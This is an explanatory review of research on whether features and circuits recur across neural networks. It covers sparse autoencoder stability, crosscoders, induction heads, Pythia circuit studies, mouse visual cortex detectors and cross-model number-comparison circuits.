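Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the sparsity setting can greatly change the share of features that are stable. They trained three dictionaries at each of three settings and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries at the same setting. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. All the studies used a similarity threshold of 0.7, but their matching rules differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

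| Study | Model | Features in dictionary | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | about 16,000 | about 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 64 | about 8,000 | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 128 | about 8,000 | 56% |
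| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 256 | about 8,000 | 3% |

At k = 256, nearly four-fifths of the features hardly ever fired, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. At the other two settings, the matches look genuine because matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates were almost uncorrelated.

The amount of training data also affects how many features recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After training on 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a strict match in the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't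 guarantee that a dictionary's features will recur.

The share of features that match across networks depends partly on the dictionary's size, sparsity and training. The best-supported finding is that subspaces recur between seeds and, for a minority of features, between related models.

### One dictionary for several models

The matching problem disappears if several models share one dictionary from the start. A crosscoder does this by giving each model its own encoder and decoder but a common set of feature scores. If feature i is active, it adds the direction dᵢᴬ to the reconstruction of model A and dᵢᴮ to that of model B. The relative lengths of these directions indicate whether the feature is shared:

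R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one does.

Crosscoder training favors shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice, so training pushes the crosscoder to learn shared features first. They confirmed this on artificial data with known features, where crosscoders consistently learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones.

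To counter the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Amplifying or suppressing the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers. The method can find differences, but it can't measure how many there are, because the researchers decide in advance how much of the dictionary to reserve.

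Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small language models they had trained separately on the same billion tokens. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. The other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Using a crosscoder, they classified 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts.

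The team classed 82% of the features as shared, but this figure is hard to interpret. They had already discarded a standard crosscoder because it classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were close to perpendicular. In the final version, they forced a set of features to have identical directions in both models. Most of the other features classed as shared still had different directions in the two models, and some had opposite ones. But separately trained models need not use the same axes, so different directions don't prove that the features differ. The classification is based on the lengths of the direction vectors, and neither lengths nor angles can establish that a feature has the same meaning in both models.

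Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested whether features have the same meaning in different models. They trained one dictionary on four models from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about a billion parameters. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. The correlation between models' activations of the same feature was 1.8 times as high as when features from separate dictionaries were matched after training. Descriptions of a feature written for one model also largely held for the others.

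Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encouraged the models to activate the same features and to do so with correlated strengths, which are two of their three signs that the models share features. Training didn't directly encourage the third, that the features have the same meaning across models. They also froze the dictionary and attached new models to it by training only an encoder and decoder for each. The frozen dictionary worked nearly as well for these models as dictionaries trained specifically for them. The features' effects on outputs agreed less well between models, with correlations of around 0.5.

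In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) describe a universal activation interface that translates several models' activations into a common space. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on that space and recorded the 32 features that each model activated for each text. For each pair of models, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, against about 0.001 for random sets. An overlap of 0.6 means that roughly 24 of the 32 features were the same.

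But the translation had been trained to put different models' activations for the same text close together, so a dictionary built on the translated activations would probably treat them alike. Kim and colleagues had also selected the models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to a reference Llama model and tested how often it picked out the matching text from 4,096 options. The models they kept scored at least 90%, while those they rejected scored 5% or less.

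This screening is arguably the more interesting result for universality, because it only fitted one linear map to align the models' representations, and it separated models that line up easily from models that don't. The high overlap among the models that passed doesn't show that the models that failed would also overlap.

Joint training leaves the language models frozen, so each must already contain the information that the shared dictionary extracts. These studies therefore show that researchers can align several models well enough to reuse one dictionary, which is valuable in practice. They can't settle the stronger claim that the models learned the same features independently, because the training method rewards agreement.

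### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

Evidence from brains avoids this problem because brains aren't trained to match artificial networks. "Zoom In" suggested that high-low frequency detectors, first found in artificial networks, might later be found in animals. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in the first area of the mouse's cortex to process images. According to the group's 2023 preprint, some of these neurons respond to a patch of the image that has two parts. The neuron responds to a texture in one part, regardless of exactly where its light and dark areas fall, and to a fixed pattern in the other. The boundary between the parts tends to follow the edges of objects where the fineness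 of detail changes.

The mouse neurons probably help find edges, much as high-low frequency detectors do. Their tuning matches less well, because the mouse neurons need a particular pattern in one part of the image, whereas the artificial detectors accept many patterns on both sides. The preprint's method also relied on an artificial network, which the team trained to predict the neurons' responses and then used to generate images that should excite them. The team confirmed the effect in live mice. A more direct test would compare how the mouse neurons and the artificial detectors respond to the same images.

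## Circuits compared across trained networks

Two networks can share a feature but compute it in different ways. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines them. Olah and colleagues note that it could have used a cruder circuit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. A network with the cruder circuit would also have a dog-head detector, whose activations would correlate strongly with those of InceptionV1's detector on ordinary photographs. But because the two detectors work differently, different images would fool them.

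This is why the two-stage test in "Zoom In" requires matching weights as well as matching features. Reading weights is slow, so most later studies instead delete or alter part of a network and measure how the output changes. These interventions show what a network relies on, but two parts with the same effect may still work differently. Comparing only activations or behavior shows even less about how the parts work.

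### Weights in vision models

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), part of the Distill Circuits thread that began with "Zoom In", comes closest to the second stage of the test. It compares weights in four convolutional networks: InceptionV1, InceptionV3, AlexNet and ResNetV2-50.

Each detector responds most strongly when the boundary between fine and smooth texture is at a particular angle. InceptionV1 builds these detectors mostly from earlier neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture at any angle, though a network could instead use neurons already tuned to the detector's angle. Neurons for fine texture excite the detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, and neurons for smooth texture do the reverse.

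To check the other networks, the Circuits researchers used non-negative matrix factorization. This method summarizes many weights as a few patterns, each pairing a group of earlier neurons with a map of where they excite or inhibit the detector. In every network, one of the two strongest patterns was for fine texture and the other was for smooth texture, and their maps were nearly mirror images.

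Since another design was possible, the agreement is evidence for a universal circuit. But it covers only one family of features and one step of computation, and the researchers judged the match by eye. Similar weights can also result from similar architecture. *Weight Banding*, another article in the thread, describes horizontal stripes in the last convolutional weights of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. AlexNet has no stripes and lacks the pooling step that the other three have before their final layers. The two texture patterns, however, also appeared in networks without the narrow connection that might have made them unusually clear in InceptionV1.

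The evidence for a universal curve circuit is thinner. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out a curve-detection algorithm from InceptionV1's weights, then built a network by hand that responds to artificial curves much as InceptionV1 does. An earlier article, *Curve Detectors* (2020), reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model the team had explored in detail, but leaves the comparison between models for a separate publication. Together, the articles make a strong case for a universal curve feature, but they explain the circuit behind it in only one network.

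### Induction heads

The best-known candidate for a universal circuit in language models involves attention heads. A transformer layer contains several heads. At each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the ones with the most weight.

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. After A B … A, it raises the probability of B. For example, if a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Dursley" and makes it a more likely next word.

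Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They tested each head on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that knowledge of ordinary language couldn't help. Induction heads formed early in training in every model with more than one layer, but never in ordinary one-layer models. The result also held for small models trained only on books.

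The models differed in size and design, but the team trained each one only once, so the study doesn't show how much the heads vary with the random seed. In small models, the researchers deleted heads and measured the effect, and their earlier work had traced the circuit in the weights. For the largest models, they had only behavioral and correlational evidence.

This matters because at least two circuits can produce the same behavior. In the circuit the team found in small models, an earlier head passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also records that the previous word was "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the position that recorded "Mrs" as the previous word and copies "Dursley" from it.

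Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position, say 12. The induction head shifts this to 13 and attends to the word there. This only works if the model adds position information to the data that passes between layers, which GPT-2 does and the 34 models don't. The behavior therefore seems close to universal among transformers with at least two layers, while the circuit depends partly on architecture.

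Even the standard circuit is only an approximate description. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test on two-layer models. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealized version, which preserved 99% of the earlier head's contribution but about 65% of the induction head's. The induction head's figure rose to about 75% when the idealized version also matched longer sequences.

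*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mamba models, which are not transformers, contain induction circuits similar in structure to those in transformers. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that move a sequence on by one step, for example from Monday to Tuesday. These heads appear in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, which the paper presents as evidence for weak universality.

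### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether a circuit found in one model still holds after more training or in a larger model. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training on four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
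- **Gendered pronouns:** referring back to Paul as "he".
- **Greater-than:** ending a war that began in 1732 in a later year.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

These circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers), not individual features. To find a circuit, the team replaced the activity on some of the model's connections with activity from a misleading prompt. They looked for the smallest set of connections they could leave unchanged while keeping at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only behavior.

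Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head lost its function just as another head took it up. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

The researchers then tested whether the algorithm had also changed, but only for indirect object identification. The algorithm has three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, "John". Others use this to steer attention away from that name. The last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", or lowers the probability of "John".

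At many points in training, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could contribute to the step. The heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and more than 70% in the last step. These shares stayed stable even as individual heads changed roles. The same algorithm appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used to detect the repeated name.

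This is good causal evidence for weak universality within the Pythia family. A change of heads doesn't count against it, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. But Tigges and colleagues only counted heads that passed a test for the role they expected, so their method is better at confirming a known algorithm than at finding a different one. Pythia models also share their training data and much of their design. The team cautions that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may show less agreement.

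Small models already provide a counterexample to the universality of circuits. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) examines three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, trained on the same retrieval task. In all three, the first useful head joined the two tokens of each input pair. After that, the circuits were very different, though all three used four heads where three would have been enough. The author traced the circuits from attention patterns and checked them by disabling heads.

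Networks with different wiring can carry out equivalent computations. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reports that separately trained transformers have different weights but share a small "core" that performs the essential computation. In one experiment, each model's core occupied a three-dimensional subspace almost perpendicular to those of the other models, but the cores had the same mathematical dynamics. In GPT-2 models of several sizes, a single direction controlled subject-verb agreement, and flipping it swapped singular and plural throughout the generated text.

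### Number comparison and image classification

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether circuits are universal. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* that language models from different families compare numbers differently. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues found in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* that pairs of vision models share most of what they need to classify images.

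Thasarathan and colleagues extended the cross-layer transcoder, an interpretable substitute for a model's MLPs that *Circuit Tracing* used to follow computation through a language model. They trained a single transcoder on two vision models at once. For each class of image, they reduced each model's circuit to its important features, then kept only the features that remained in both.

| | Bhardia and colleagues | Thasarathan and colleagues |
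|---|---|---|
| Models | Language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters | Pairs of large vision models |
| Task | Comparing numbers | Classifying images |
| Evidence | Causal interventions | Accuracy of reduced circuits, and transfer of a class between models |
| What would count as shared | The same kind of components doing the work at a similar stage | The same features remaining in both circuits |
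| Agreement | Qwen models all use a few localized attention heads | A few hundred shared features give 89–98% of full-circuit accuracy |
| Disagreement | In other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components | Hundreds of other features in the common dictionary matter to only one model's circuit |

Both results can be true. Suppose two language models both have a feature for "the first number is larger", but one computes it with three late heads and the other with dozens of earlier components. The models would share a feature by the vision study's standard but have different circuits by the language study's standard.

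The 89–98% figure is a share of the full circuit's accuracy, not of the original model's. If a full circuit classified 80% of images correctly, accuracy with the shared features alone would be between 71% and 78%. As with crosscoders, training one tool on both models makes it more likely to find common features. Transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps in the original model, which could make two circuits look more alike than they are.

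Thasarathan and colleagues' transfer experiment is harder to dismiss. They moved a class from one model to another without training the receiving model further. This works only if the receiving model can use the transferred features, although it needn't have learned to compute them in the same way.

In the language study, the agreement among Qwen models is weak evidence for universality because they come from one developer, Alibaba, and probably share much of their data and training recipe. The contrast with other families is more informative, but families differ in data, design and training, so it doesn't show which of these causes the difference.

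The contrast also appears outside Qwen. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares two much smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, by disabling components. In GPT-2 Small, number comparison depends mainly on two attention heads. In Pythia-160M, it involves five heads and the MLPs in the last two layers, which also help with subject-verb agreement.

Some differences between circuits may come from the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in the same Pythia models using different sets of inputs and found different connections each time. But connections found with only one set of inputs also improved accuracy on the others, which suggests that each search found part of the same mechanism. Circuit comparisons between models therefore need a baseline for how much circuits vary within each model, just as sparse autoencoder comparisons do.

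### Similar representations and different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026) argue in *Convergence Without Understanding* that models can represent a problem similarly and still reason about it differently. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models from eight families. For most comparisons they used 14 of these models, or 91 pairs. They measured similarity between layers with CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced, and did not compare weights or trace circuits.

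Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could use the activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer between models, but findings about later reasoning probably won't.

The results don't fully support this conclusion. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison, so much of the early similarity may come from architecture. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. A low score in late layers doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason differently, because those layers prepare outputs for vocabularies that differ between models.

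A classifier that Usama and Chang trained to predict correctness in one model was right 66% of the time in another, only slightly better than the 62.9% it would get by always guessing the more common outcome. They also removed the activity most closely tied to correctness, which changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. The models evidently don't depend much on this information, but these results don't show whether they share the circuits that produce their answers.

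In three of the four subjects Usama and Chang studied, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.89 on problems that most models got right and 0.76 on the hardest. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so successful models have to use similar ones. But Bhardia and colleagues found that model families compare two numbers in different ways, even though few arithmetic tasks are more constrained.
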